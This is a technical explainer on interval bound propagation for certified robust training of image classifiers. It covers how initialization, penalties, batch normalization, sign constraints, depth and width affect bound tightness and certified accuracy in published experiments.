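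| Initialization | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming (Gaussian) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| IBP initialization | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In CNN7, n is 27 in the first layer, 576 in the second and third, 1,152 in the fourth and fifth, and 32,768 in the sixth. The growth factors for the second to sixth layers multiply to about 117,000 with Xavier initialization and nearly 7 million with Kaiming. Training at the full radius from the first step would start with boxes enlarged this much, which is one reason practitioners raise ε slowly from zero. A long warm-up (the period in which ε rises) allows time for training to adjust the weights and shrink the boxes, but it takes a lot of computation.

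### Rescaling the weights

The initialization in the last row of the table, which Shi and colleagues proposed, sets the growth factor to 1. A normal variable with standard deviation σ has average absolute value σ√(2/π), so the condition (n/2)σ√(2/π) = 1 gives:

σ = √(2π)/n

For n = 576 this is 0.0044, compared with 0.059 for Kaiming initialization. Networks with shortcut connections need another correction. A shortcut adds a layer's input to its output, and if the two boxes are equally wide, their sum is twice as wide as either. Shi and colleagues suggest dividing the weights after each shortcut by 2.

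Smaller weights keep the layer-wise box steady but leave τ unchanged, because rescaling a layer multiplies both radii by the same factor. For the random linear network of width 64, two choices of scale give these average changes between the first and seventh layers:

| Standard deviation | Optimal radius | Layer-wise radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√64 = 0.125 | × 0.98 | × 68,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
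| √(π/2)/64 = 0.020 | × 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | × 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The smaller standard deviation is half of √(2π)/64 because a linear network has no ReLU to halve the intervals. The larger weights keep the true box steady but make the interval box explode, while the smaller weights keep the interval box steady but shrink the true box almost to nothing. The smaller weights also shrink the ordinary signal. Shi and colleagues note that the lower variance of the outputs may hurt early in the warm-up, when ε is tiny and training is close to ordinary training.

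The IBP loss doesn't reveal this looseness. Mao and colleagues compared τ with the reciprocal of the IBP loss in untrained networks, using the initialization of Shi and colleagues. As they added layers, τ fell exponentially while the reciprocal rose slightly, so the deeper networks had a slightly lower loss. Widening the networks lowered τ polynomially and left the reciprocal almost constant.

### Penalties during warm-up

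Initialization fixes box size only at the start, so Shi and colleagues added two penalties to the loss during warm-up. One acts on the average box width at each hidden layer, much as Morawiecki and colleagues had done with squared widths. Let Δ₀ be the average width of the input box and Δᵢ that of the box at hidden layer i, before ReLU. With m hidden layers and a tolerance t, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.5, the penalty is:

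box penalty = (1/(tm)) Σᵢ max(0, t − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

A layer adds nothing to the sum unless its box is more than twice as wide as the input box. At four times the width, its term is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5, or 0.5, before averaging over the layers. The term always stays below 1, so a single layer with a very wide box can't dominate the sum.

The other penalty counters the tendency of IBP training to make neurons inactive. For each layer, Shi and colleagues take the centres of the neurons' intervals and compare how much the always-active and always-inactive neurons contribute to their mean. They call the ratio of these contributions αᵢ, and βᵢ is the corresponding ratio for the variance. Both are near 1 in a balanced layer. The penalty is:

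balance penalty = (1/(tm)) Σᵢ [max(0, t − min(αᵢ, 1/αᵢ)) + max(0, t − min(βᵢ, 1/βᵢ))]

The penalty is zero as long as both ratios lie between one half and 2. Almost every neuron is unstable at first, so the penalty applies only once there is at least one active and one inactive neuron. On CIFAR-10, the two penalties together start with a weight of 0.5, which falls to zero as ε reaches its target. The rest of training uses only the IBP loss.

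Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CNN7 at 8/255, with batch normalization after every hidden layer and 160 epochs of training. The certified accuracies are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.45 points.

| Initialization | Penalties | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | none | 33.0% |
| IBP | none | 32.4% |
| IBP | box | 33.3% |
| IBP | balance | 33.5% |
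| Xavier | both | 33.7% |
| IBP | both | 34.4% |

The new initialization didn't help by itself and may have done slight harm. Combined with the penalties, it improved results by about 0.8 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that its effect fades while ε is still small, but that it gives the box penalty a better starting point. They also report that it matters more for deep networks, where the bounds grow more. In a ResNeXt trained on Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the error most clearly in the early epochs.

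### Batch normalization

Batch normalization makes it harder for a network to reduce the box penalty just by shrinking its weights. Smaller weights narrow every box, but the layer then divides by the standard deviation of its unperturbed outputs, which has shrunk by the same factor, so the normalized box is as wide as before. To reduce the penalty, training has to narrow the boxes relative to that standard deviation.

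Shi and colleagues also tested the shift (subtracting the mean) and the scaling (dividing by the standard deviation) separately on CNN7 at 8/255. Either alone gave less than half the gain of full normalization. Certified accuracy reached 31.9% with the shift and 32.2% with the scaling. The shift moves the centres of the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons have intervals entirely below zero. It lowered the share of inactive neurons by about six percentage points, to 84.7%. Scaling alone lowered it further, to 80.4%. The reason is less clear, but Shi and colleagues conjecture that easier optimization makes training less likely to switch neurons off.

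Batch normalization also works against the new initialization. The calculation behind σ = √(2π)/n leaves out its division by the standard deviation, which widens the intervals again whenever the standard deviation of a layer's outputs is below 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the initialization still had an effect. In the first epoch of training CNN7 on CIFAR-10, the logarithm of the ratio between the widths of the last box and the input box was 11.6 with their initialization and 16.3 without it. By the fourth epoch, the figures were 11.2 and 11.9. If these are natural logarithms, the last box was about 100 times as wide without their initialization in the first epoch, but only about twice as wide by the fourth. Even with their initialization, the last box was still about 100,000 times as wide as the input box.

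Batch normalization can change τ slightly, because it scales each channel by a different amount and so makes some paths count more than others. As long as its multipliers are positive, it can't remove the conflict between paths of opposite sign, but a gradient step can, because it can reverse the signs of individual weights. The first gradient step also ends the independence that all these formulas assume, so they describe only untrained networks.

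## What interval training demands of the weights

In a linear network, interval bounds are exact when no two paths between the same input and output have weight products with opposite signs. This condition severely limits the signs the weights can have.

### Exact interval bounds

Mao and colleagues work out which two-layer linear networks are propagation invariant, meaning that τ is 1 and the optimal and layer-wise radii agree for every input box. Let wₖⱼ again be the weight from input j to hidden neuron k, and let uᵢₖ be the weight from that neuron to output i, so that this path contributes uᵢₖwₖⱼ. The network is propagation invariant if and only if, for each input-output pair, the absolute value of the summed contributions equals the sum of their absolute values. This holds exactly when all nonzero contributions for that pair have the same sign.

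A linear network without negative weights meets this condition at any depth, but raising an input can then never lower an output. Negative weights are also possible, but the condition restricts the combinations of signs even with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose a hidden neuron has nonzero weights w₁ and w₂ from the inputs and u₁ and u₂ to the outputs. Its four paths contribute u₁w₁, u₁w₂, u₂w₁ and u₂w₂. Their product is (u₁u₂w₁w₂)², which is positive, so an even number of them are negative. In a propagation-invariant network, each contribution has the same sign as the overall effect of that input on that output. An even number of the four overall effects must therefore be negative too, so any three signs determine the fourth.

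A conference poster by Mao and colleagues gives an example that breaks this rule, with y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂. Only one of the four effects is negative. One way to compute these outputs in two layers is:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ and y₂ = 0.5h₁ − 3.5h₂

The true radii are 3ε and 7ε, but IBP gives 4ε and 8ε, so τ is 0.75 for the first output and 0.875 for the second. Other nonzero weights would give different values, but never 1 for both outputs.

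Networks with some zero weights can be an exception to this rule. If the first layer copies the inputs (h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂) and only the second combines them, each input-output pair has just one nonzero path, so the bounds are exact. The poster omits this exception, but the current version of the paper states the rule only for nonzero weights.

### Counting the free signs

In a larger matrix of overall effects, the rule applies to every choice of two rows and two columns. If no entry is zero, the signs in the first row and first column determine all the others, because each remaining entry forms a two-by-two block with the top-left entry, one other entry from the first row, and one from the first column. A d × d matrix therefore has only 2d − 1 free signs out of d². That is 19 of 100 when d is 10, and 1,023 of 262,144, or about 0.4%, when d is 512.

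The signs in any two rows must either all match or all be opposite. If two outputs both rise when one input rises, a change in any other input must also move them both in the same direction. Among any three outputs, at least two move together in this way. These outputs can still differ in how strongly they respond, because the rule restricts only signs.

More layers make the condition stricter because more paths must have the same sign. If every hidden layer has width d, a network of L layers has d^(L−1) paths between each input and output. Seven layers with hidden width 64 give about 69 billion. Mao and colleagues analyse only the two-layer case in detail, but the condition extends to any fully connected linear network without zero weights. It holds if every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, can be marked plus or minus so that weights between neurons with the same mark are positive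 and weights between neurons with different marks are negative. The sign of a path then depends only on the marks at its two ends. Each additional layer of width d adds d² weights but only d marks that can be chosen freely.

In a ReLU network, the condition applies only to neurons that are active near a given image. An inactive neuron removes the paths through it, so training can tighten the bounds by switching neurons off as well as by aligning signs. In the runs of Shi and colleagues, most neurons ended up inactive. *CTBENCH* compares the share of active neurons across methods, including TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an adversarial search for the rest. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than plain IBP but achieved better natural and certified accuracy, so inactive neurons don't necessarily reduce accuracy. At a radius of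 0.3, both methods kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active than IBP.

### The theorem on training

If two linear networks compute the same function, they have the same ordinary loss and the same optimal box. The one with higher tightness has the narrower layer-wise box and therefore the lower IBP loss. For example, an overall effect of 2 can come from two paths contributing 2 and 0, with an interval radius of 2ε, or 3 and −1, with a radius of 4ε. The IBP loss is therefore lower when paths agree in sign, although this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such paths.

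Mao and colleagues prove a result about the direction of the gradient. Let W* = |W_L ⋯ W₁| and W† = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| be the matrices that turn input radii into optimal and layer-wise output radii. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem concludes that, for every ε:

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0

The gradients are taken over the network's parameters, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. In words, a very small gradient-descent step on the extra loss caused by the intervals doesn't lower tightness. The theorem assumes the following:

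1. The network is linear, the loss is cross-entropy on the IBP output box, and every input value lies between −1 and 1.
2. W* and W† are differentiable in the parameters, and every entry of W† is positive.
3. Tightness is positive and equal for all input-output pairs, so that W* = τW†, and this remains true under small changes of the parameters.
4. For some constant c from 0 up to but not including 1, every pair satisfies ‖∇W*ᵢⱼ‖/W*ᵢⱼ ≤ c ‖∇W†ᵢⱼ‖/W†ᵢⱼ.
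5. The constant also satisfies 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of W*. It is enough that c ≤ 1/(1 + 4M).

The fourth assumption makes the interval radius more sensitive than the true radius, in relative terms, so a step that raises τ works mainly by shrinking W†. This narrows the boxes and lowers the extra loss. The same step also moves the scores at the centre of the box, which could raise the extra loss. The fifth assumption keeps this movement small enough that the narrowing outweighs it. This assumption is stricter when the outputs are more sensitive to the inputs. When M is 1, c can be as large as 0.28, but when M is 10, it can only be about 0.046.

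The current (2026) version of the paper has proofs formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that actual networks satisfy those assumptions.

Many networks don't satisfy these assumptions. The fourth fails in every two-layer linear network whose weights can all change independently. A small change to uᵢₖ or wₖⱼ changes W*ᵢⱼ and W†ᵢⱼ by the same amount, apart from the sign, so the two gradients are equally long. Because W*ᵢⱼ is never larger than W†ᵢⱼ, dividing by it makes the left side at least as large as the ratio on the right, and no c below 1 can satisfy the assumption. Deeper networks can satisfy it for particular weights, but in wide random ones the relative gradient of W* is typically much larger than that of W†. The third assumption is also restrictive, because changing one first-layer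 weight directly affects the tightness for only one input.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover the start of training from ordinary random weights. It also leaves out the gradient of the ordinary loss, which is part of every IBP training step. The evidence that IBP training raises tightness comes mainly from measurements.

### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues measured local tightness on CIFAR-10 in a four-layer convolutional network trained with five methods. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard form of adversarial training. COLT, by Balunović and Vechev, trains with bounds more precise than intervals and uses no IBP. IBP-R, an earlier method from De Palma and colleagues, adds a weak IBP term to adversarial training.

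| Method | Radius | τ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
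| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences from the other methods mean little. The differences in tightness are much larger. If the network were linear throughout the box, it would have to be truly robust at 1.25 times the radius for IBP to certify it at 2/255 after IBP training, 5.5 times after SABR training and 1,000 times after PGD training. The radius for PGD is nearly eight times the full pixel range.

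At both radii, the higher a network's tightness, the lower its natural accuracy. IBP training lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points at 2/255 and 27 at 8/255 compared with PGD. Mao and colleagues attribute this loss to the restrictions on the weights. That is plausible given the sign rule, since a network with τ near 1 has little room for opposing paths. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these restrictions, because IBP training also shrinks the boxes and switches neurons off, both of which can reduce accuracy.

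A second experiment varied the training radius on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network from 0.00001 to 0.05 of the pixel range. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP and SABR until it reached about 0.98, but barely changed under PGD. So adversarial training over a larger box is not enough to make the bounds tight; the loss has to include interval bounds. The tighter networks had much lower natural accuracy. Their certified accuracy was lower at radii up to 0.005 but higher from 0.01 upwards.

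### Changing SABR's box

In SABR, λ is the radius of the small box relative to ε. Changing it varies how strongly the interval bounds affect training while keeping everything else the same. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with different values of λ. Reducing λ from 1 lowered tightness sharply and raised both natural and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Over most of this range, having less constrained weights helped accuracy more than looser intervals hurt it.

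They then varied ε for three fixed values of λ on a three-layer network. Tightness depended mainly on the product λε, the radius of the box that passes through the network. A network trained at a large ε with a small λ ended up about as loose as one trained at a small ε with a large λ. They found the same on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2. So the size of the training box largely determines how restricted the weights become, rather than the radius at which the network has to be robust.

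STAPS loosens the restriction in another way, by combining SABR's small box with the split used in TAPS. Moving more ReLU layers into the part with the adversarial search lowered tightness and raised natural and certified accuracy, though changing λ had a stronger effect.

### Robust networks with loose intervals

These results are a reason not to treat tightness as a goal. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tightness of only 0.033 but certifies 62.0% of the test images, compared with 51.3% for IBP. COLT has a tightness of 0.009 and certifies nearly as many images as IBP-R. Mao and colleagues themselves conclude that high tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified accuracy.

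A network with loose interval bounds can still be certified, because a complete verifier can prove robustness by other means. The CNN7 results in *CTBENCH* for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show how much this matters. The middle column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly under strong attacks, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
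|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |

After IBP training, the verifier certified nearly every image that survived the attacks. After MTL-IBP training, the share it certified was 3.3 percentage points below the share that survived, but 11.6 points more of the images survived than after IBP training. The PGD-trained network withstood attacks best but was practically impossible to certify, since the verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Training therefore has to make the network easier to verify, but at this radius it needs to do this far less than plain IBP training does.

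*CTBENCH* also compared tightness with certified accuracy across certified training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the smaller radii, the tighter a method's networks were, the lower their certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. The comparison leaves out adversarial training, which produces very loose networks that the verifier can't handle, so it doesn't show that still looser networks would be better. In the four-layer network at 2/255, COLT was nine times as tight as PGD adversarial training and IBP-R was 33 times as tight, so a small increase in tightness may be enough.

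The best level of tightness also depends on the method and the verifier. In the λ experiment it was near 0.5, much higher than in the best networks of *CTBENCH*. This may be because Mao and colleagues allowed the verifier only 200 seconds per image in that experiment, which favours networks that are easier to certify. For SABR at 2/255, *CTBENCH* also shrank the output boxes of every ReLU, which weakens the restriction further.

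Certified training helps verifiers in ways that tightness doesn't measure. For example, a complete verifier has fewer cases to check when fewer neurons are unstable. *CTBENCH* estimated the number of unstable neurons by sampling 50 perturbations per image and counting the neurons that switched. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, an IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. Sampling can miss some switches, but for certified networks the estimates were close to the upper limits from IBP.

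The objection is weaker at larger radii. In the four-layer network at 8/255, SABR and IBP certified about three points more than IBP-R, and both had a tightness above 0.9. *CTBENCH* found no clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy at larger radii, although all the networks were much tighter than at smaller radii. Its IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP networks for 8/255 certified 35.28%, 35.34% and 35.41%, which are too close to favour any of them. However, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy was 5.8 points higher than IBP's.

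### Narrow layers

Opposing paths are harder to avoid when a hidden layer has fewer neurons than inputs, because the layer has to combine or discard some inputs. A layer with at least as many neurons as inputs can copy each input to its own neuron, and the next layer can then combine them.

Mao and colleagues study the effect of such a bottleneck on a linear reconstruction task. Each data point has d values, but the data vary in only k independent directions. Image datasets similarly tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The first layer compresses a point into k numbers, and the second restores the d values. If the layers use the right k directions, they reconstruct every data point exactly. But a perturbation can change each value independently, so most points in the box around a data point don't lie in those directions.

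The bottleneck theorem assumes that the k directions are perpendicular to one another and drawn uniformly at random. Each has length 1, so its d entries have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)). A bottleneck neuron adds the radii of all d inputs, which gives it a radius of about √(2d/π) ε. Each restored value then adds up k such radii, weighted by entries of average size √(2/(πd)). The factors of √d cancel, leaving:

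layer-wise radius ≈ (2k/π) ε

In the true radius, the effects that pass through different bottleneck neurons partly cancel, so it grows only like the square root of k:

optimal radius ≈ √(2k/π) ε

The approximations hold on average when d is much larger than k, and the second also requires a fairly large k. At k = 100, the layer-wise radius is about 64ε and the optimal one about 8ε. Their ratio of 1/8 equals the expected tightness of a random two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons. Simulations by Mao and colleagues matched the formulas, with the factor 2/π accurate to two decimal places from d = 100 up.

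The layer thus enlarges the box eightfold even with perfect bounds, although it reproduces every data point exactly. A training method with better bounds would remove only the other factor of 8. A layer of width d can instead copy the inputs, which keeps the radius at ε with either calculation. Mao and colleagues take this as a reason interval training needs wide layers.

The theorem supports that conclusion only indirectly, because the true radius and the interval radius both grow with the bottleneck width k. Widening a random bottleneck from 100 to 400 neurons would double the true radius and quadruple the interval radius. Even at full width, random perpendicular directions would give a layer-wise radius of about (2d/π) ε, while the true radius would be ε. Extra width helps only if training uses it to separate the inputs.

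A random linear embedding is also only a proxy for a layer in a classifier. The main directions of variation in photographs aren't random, and training can find others that produce narrower intervals. For example, if the data varied only in k of the original pixel values, k neurons could copy those pixels without enlarging the box. A classifier also doesn't have to reconstruct the image. CNN7's first convolution turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536, and its narrowest hidden layer, with 512 neurons, comes just before the class scores. By then the network can discard most of the image, so how many neurons it needs there has to be determined by experiment.

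## Depth and width in trained networks: the experiments

The formulas for random networks predict that adding layers loosens interval bounds far more than adding neurons does. Training changes the weights so much that this prediction may not hold for trained networks. To test it, Mao and colleagues trained networks of different depths and widths.

### From 3 to 13 layers

They trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, using plain IBP at a radius of 2/255. For each network they measured tightness and the percentage of training images that interval bounds alone could certify. They used training images to see how well each network could fit its data while the interval loss restricted its weights.

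This percentage peaked at seven layers and then dropped, so added layers did not simply make the network more powerful. Tightness fell rapidly up to seven layers and rose afterwards. A conference poster by Mao and colleagues plots the accuracies on an axis marked from 40% to 60% and the tightness of the trained networks on one marked from 0.7 to 1.

Their explanation has four steps:

1. More layers give a network more capacity, which should improve its fit.
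2. More layers also make its interval bounds looser at the start of training.
3. Training therefore has to tighten the bounds.
4. Tightening restricts the weights, which worsens the fit.

On this account, tightening costs more than capacity brings in once a network has more than seven layers.

The claim about capacity holds in a weak sense, because extra layers can't reduce what a network can fit if they keep the number of channels and the image size. A convolution can copy its input by giving weight 1 to the centre of the patch in the same channel and 0 to everything else. The copied values come out of a ReLU, so they are never negative and the next ReLU doesn't change them. Batch normalization has two trainable numbers per channel that can undo its shift and scaling once its statistics are fixed. Intervals also pass through such a layer unchanged, so for every seven-layer network there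 is a 13-layer network that has the same scores and interval bounds and certifies the same images. Since deeper networks can represent something at least as good, the drop after seven layers reflects what gradient descent finds.

The rise up to seven layers may not be due to depth alone either. Kaulen and colleagues describe a five-layer network, CNN5, that they took from Mao and colleagues. Two of its three convolutions have stride 2, so its fully connected layer receives 8,192 values, compared with 32,768 in CNN7. By my count of the layer sizes, CNN5 has about 4.3 million parameters, a quarter as many as CNN7.

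 If the depth experiment used this network, part of the gain between five and seven layers may come from the larger fully connected layer.

Depth loosens the bounds before training. For untrained networks of the same depths, the tightness axis on the poster runs from 10⁻² down to 10⁻¹⁸. Training removes nearly all of this looseness at every depth, so the gap in tightness between the shallowest and deepest networks shrinks from many orders of magnitude to a few tenths.

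A small gap remains, but beyond seven layers the networks that started out looser ended up tighter. The explanation accounts for why training must tighten a deeper network more, but not why it should overshoot, since certification at 2/255 requires no higher τ from 13 layers than from seven.

The deeper the network, the tighter each layer must be to reach the same overall tightness. Suppose every hidden layer multiplies tightness by the same factor. To reach a τ of 0.8, a three-layer network needs a factor of 0.89 at each of its two hidden layers, a seven-layer network needs 0.96 at each of six, and a 13-layer network needs 0.98 at each of twelve. Paths in the deepest network therefore have to agree in sign almost perfectly at every layer. This could explain why a deep network fits worse at the same tightness, but it doesn't explain the rise in tightness.

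On both sides of the peak, accuracy and tightness moved in opposite directions, as expected if tightening the bounds worsens the fit. But a poor fit could also cause tight bounds. A network that has learned little, or whose neurons are mostly inactive, has few paths that could conflict, so its bounds are tight. The share of active neurons at each depth would help distinguish the two explanations, but Mao and colleagues don't report it.

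### Optimization difficulty as a rival cause

A 13-layer network could copy a seven-layer one, so some failure of optimization is involved. The pressure to tighten the bounds may cause this failure, as Mao and colleagues suggest, or the cause may be simpler, such as a warm-up too short for a deep network.

The training settings came from earlier work, most of it on CNN7. After one epoch of ordinary training, the radius rose for 80 epochs and then stayed at its full value for another 80. The learning rate started at 0.005 and fell to a fifth of its value at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140. Shi and colleagues had already noted that interval bounds grow more in deeper networks, so 13 layers might need a slower schedule. Mao and colleagues remark that a peak at seven layers is consistent with the popularity of CNN7. But if settings developed on CNN7 helped produce the peak, this consistency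 is not independent evidence.

Training the same networks without interval bounds would show whether 13 layers without shortcut connections are a problem in themselves. Retuning the settings at each depth would show how much of the drop comes from the schedule.

The experiment also covers only one dataset, one radius and one training method. At 8/255, IBP training raised the tightness of even the four-layer network from the previous section to 0.98, which leaves little room for differences between depths. SABR and MTL-IBP need less tightening than plain IBP, so if the explanation is right, their accuracy should peak at more than seven layers.

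The accuracy measure also limits what the experiments show, because it doesn't cover new images or count images as certified if only a complete verifier could certify them. Leaving out the latter probably matters little for networks trained with plain IBP, since their bounds are tight, but it would matter a great deal for a deeper network trained with SABR.

### Half to sixteen times the width

Mao and colleagues then varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard, keeping the same dataset, radius and training method. This time certified accuracy on the training images rose with each increase in width, but by less and less, while tightness gradually declined. The poster marks the accuracy axis from 50% to 60% and the trained-tightness axis from 0.7 to 0.8.

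In their explanation, training has less to make up for here, because added width loosens the initial bounds far less than added depth does.

They also cite the bottleneck theorem, but it fits this experiment less well than it seems to. Kaulen and colleagues later reused Mao and colleagues' narrow and wide versions of CNN7, and list 512 neurons for the fully connected hidden layer in both. Widening therefore adds channels to the convolutions but doesn't relieve the bottleneck at the narrowest hidden layer.

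Widening the network also adds far more parameters than deepening it, but the two changes are closer in multiplications per image. Doubling the width raises that count by a factor of about 3.8, and adding six 128-channel convolutions raises it by a factor of 2.5. The smaller increase in computation therefore doesn't fully explain why added depth fails to help, but a comparison at equal parameter count might give a different result.

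### Test accuracy of wider networks

Mao and colleagues then compared standard and widened networks on test images, using a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They quadrupled the width for MNIST and doubled it for the other datasets. Each arrow in the table leads from the standard network to the wider one. The last column gives the certified accuracy that *CTBENCH* obtained with the same method and verifier at standard width, after retuning.

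| Benchmark | Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Standard width, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.26% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% | 98.40% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.80% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% | 55.99% |
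| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% | 63.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% | 35.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% | 19.82% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% | 20.96% |

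The added width improved certified accuracy in ten of Mao and colleagues' eleven settings, although they write that it does so "in all settings". The exception was IBP at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points. The average change over all eleven settings was a gain of 0.36 points.

Repeated training runs can vary by half a point, and most of these changes are no larger than that, so they mean little individually. Only the gains of 1.16 points for IBP-R at 2/255 and 0.83 points for SABR at 8/255 are clearly larger. The results are more convincing together, because if width made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, ten or more rises out of eleven would occur about once in 170 tries.

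The comparisons may not be entirely fair, though. The standard-width figures for SABR at 2/255 exactly match those its developers published, so they probably come from the earlier paper. If so, any effect of differences in training between the two papers would be counted as an effect of width. At 8/255, the developers had published a certified accuracy of 35.13% for standard width, higher than the widened network's 34.95%.

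The retuned standard network certified more images than the wider network in six of the ten settings that have results for both. A width effect of a few tenths of a point is therefore easy to confuse with differences in tuning. Width might still help, since retuning might have improved the wider networks too.

On Tiny ImageNet, Mao and colleagues also tested half the standard width. Going from half to standard width raised certified accuracy by 0.70 points with IBP and 0.67 with SABR. Going from standard to double width added 0.46 and 0.15 points. The gains shrink as width grows, as they did on the CIFAR-10 training images.

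Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might seem marginal but compare them with several years of progress in training methods. The comparison was reasonable at the time for MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where published results ranged from about 93.0% to 93.6%. *CTBENCH* has since weakened it by retuning six certified training methods, all of which reached between 93.64% and 93.95% on the standard network.

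There may be little left to gain on that benchmark with any architecture. *CTBENCH* counted how many of the six trained networks could be certified on each of the 10,000 test images. All six could be certified on 9,180 images and none on 452, so the choice of method mattered for only 368. If the networks failed independently, we would expect practically no images on which all six fail. The same pattern of shared failures appeared with other architectures, which suggests that some images are hard for certified networks in general.

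*CTBENCH* offers little other evidence on architecture. Its main results all use CNN7, and it adds CNN5 only to check its implementation against De Palma and colleagues' on another network.

### A fully connected network

The largest gain from width came in a fully connected network with six hidden layers, which Mao and colleagues trained on MNIST using IBP at a radius of 0.1.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
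|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Certified accuracy rose by 12 points, far more than random variation could explain, while tightness fell slightly. This experiment does widen the narrowest layers. Even a layer of 400 neurons can't copy all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the result is consistent with the idea that narrow layers force intervals to grow.

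A shortage of capacity would explain the gain from widening equally well. The number of weights rose from about 129,000 to 1.1 million, and even the widest network was far less accurate than CNN7, which certifies over 98% of the images at this radius. A network this weak has much more to gain from added neurons than CNN7. To separate the two causes, one could widen the same network under ordinary training and see how much of the gain remains.

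### Tuning each architecture separately

All of these comparisons share a weakness that Kaulen and colleagues criticize across the field. Researchers typically report one configuration per method, often with settings inherited from earlier papers. When Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, they found that several of them mattered. Plain IBP did better when training kept some weight on the ordinary loss. SABR benefited from a longer warm-up on CIFAR-10 but a shorter one on Tiny ImageNet.

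Tuning can matter far more than width. On Tiny ImageNet, one of their SABR configurations certified 28.86% of images at standard width, compared with 20.96% in *CTBENCH*, while doubling the width had added 0.15 points. If the best settings differ this much between datasets, they may well differ between architectures too, and a comparison with fixed settings then favours the network they suit.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore ran their search separately for five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: CNN5, the narrow, standard and wide versions of CNN7, and the nine-layer CNN9. The narrow version halves the standard number of convolution channels, and the wide version doubles it. They combined the results from all five architectures into one Pareto front for each training method.

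Wide CNN7 gave very strong results across the whole range of trade-offs, but it didn't displace the smaller networks:

- With SABR, standard CNN7 supplied more than half of the front, especially where certified accuracy was high.
- With MTL-IBP, the front included three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5.
- With CROWN-IBP, which computes more precise bounds for the final layer than plain IBP does, the front also included one CNN5.
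- With plain IBP, one standard CNN7 reached the front, with a trade-off similar to those of the wide networks.

Kaulen and colleagues name neither CNN9 nor narrow CNN7 among the networks on these fronts. The absence of CNN9 is the best available evidence that the depth result isn't just due to badly chosen settings. It also counts against the prediction that SABR and MTL-IBP benefit from more than seven layers, although CNN9 is only slightly deeper than that.

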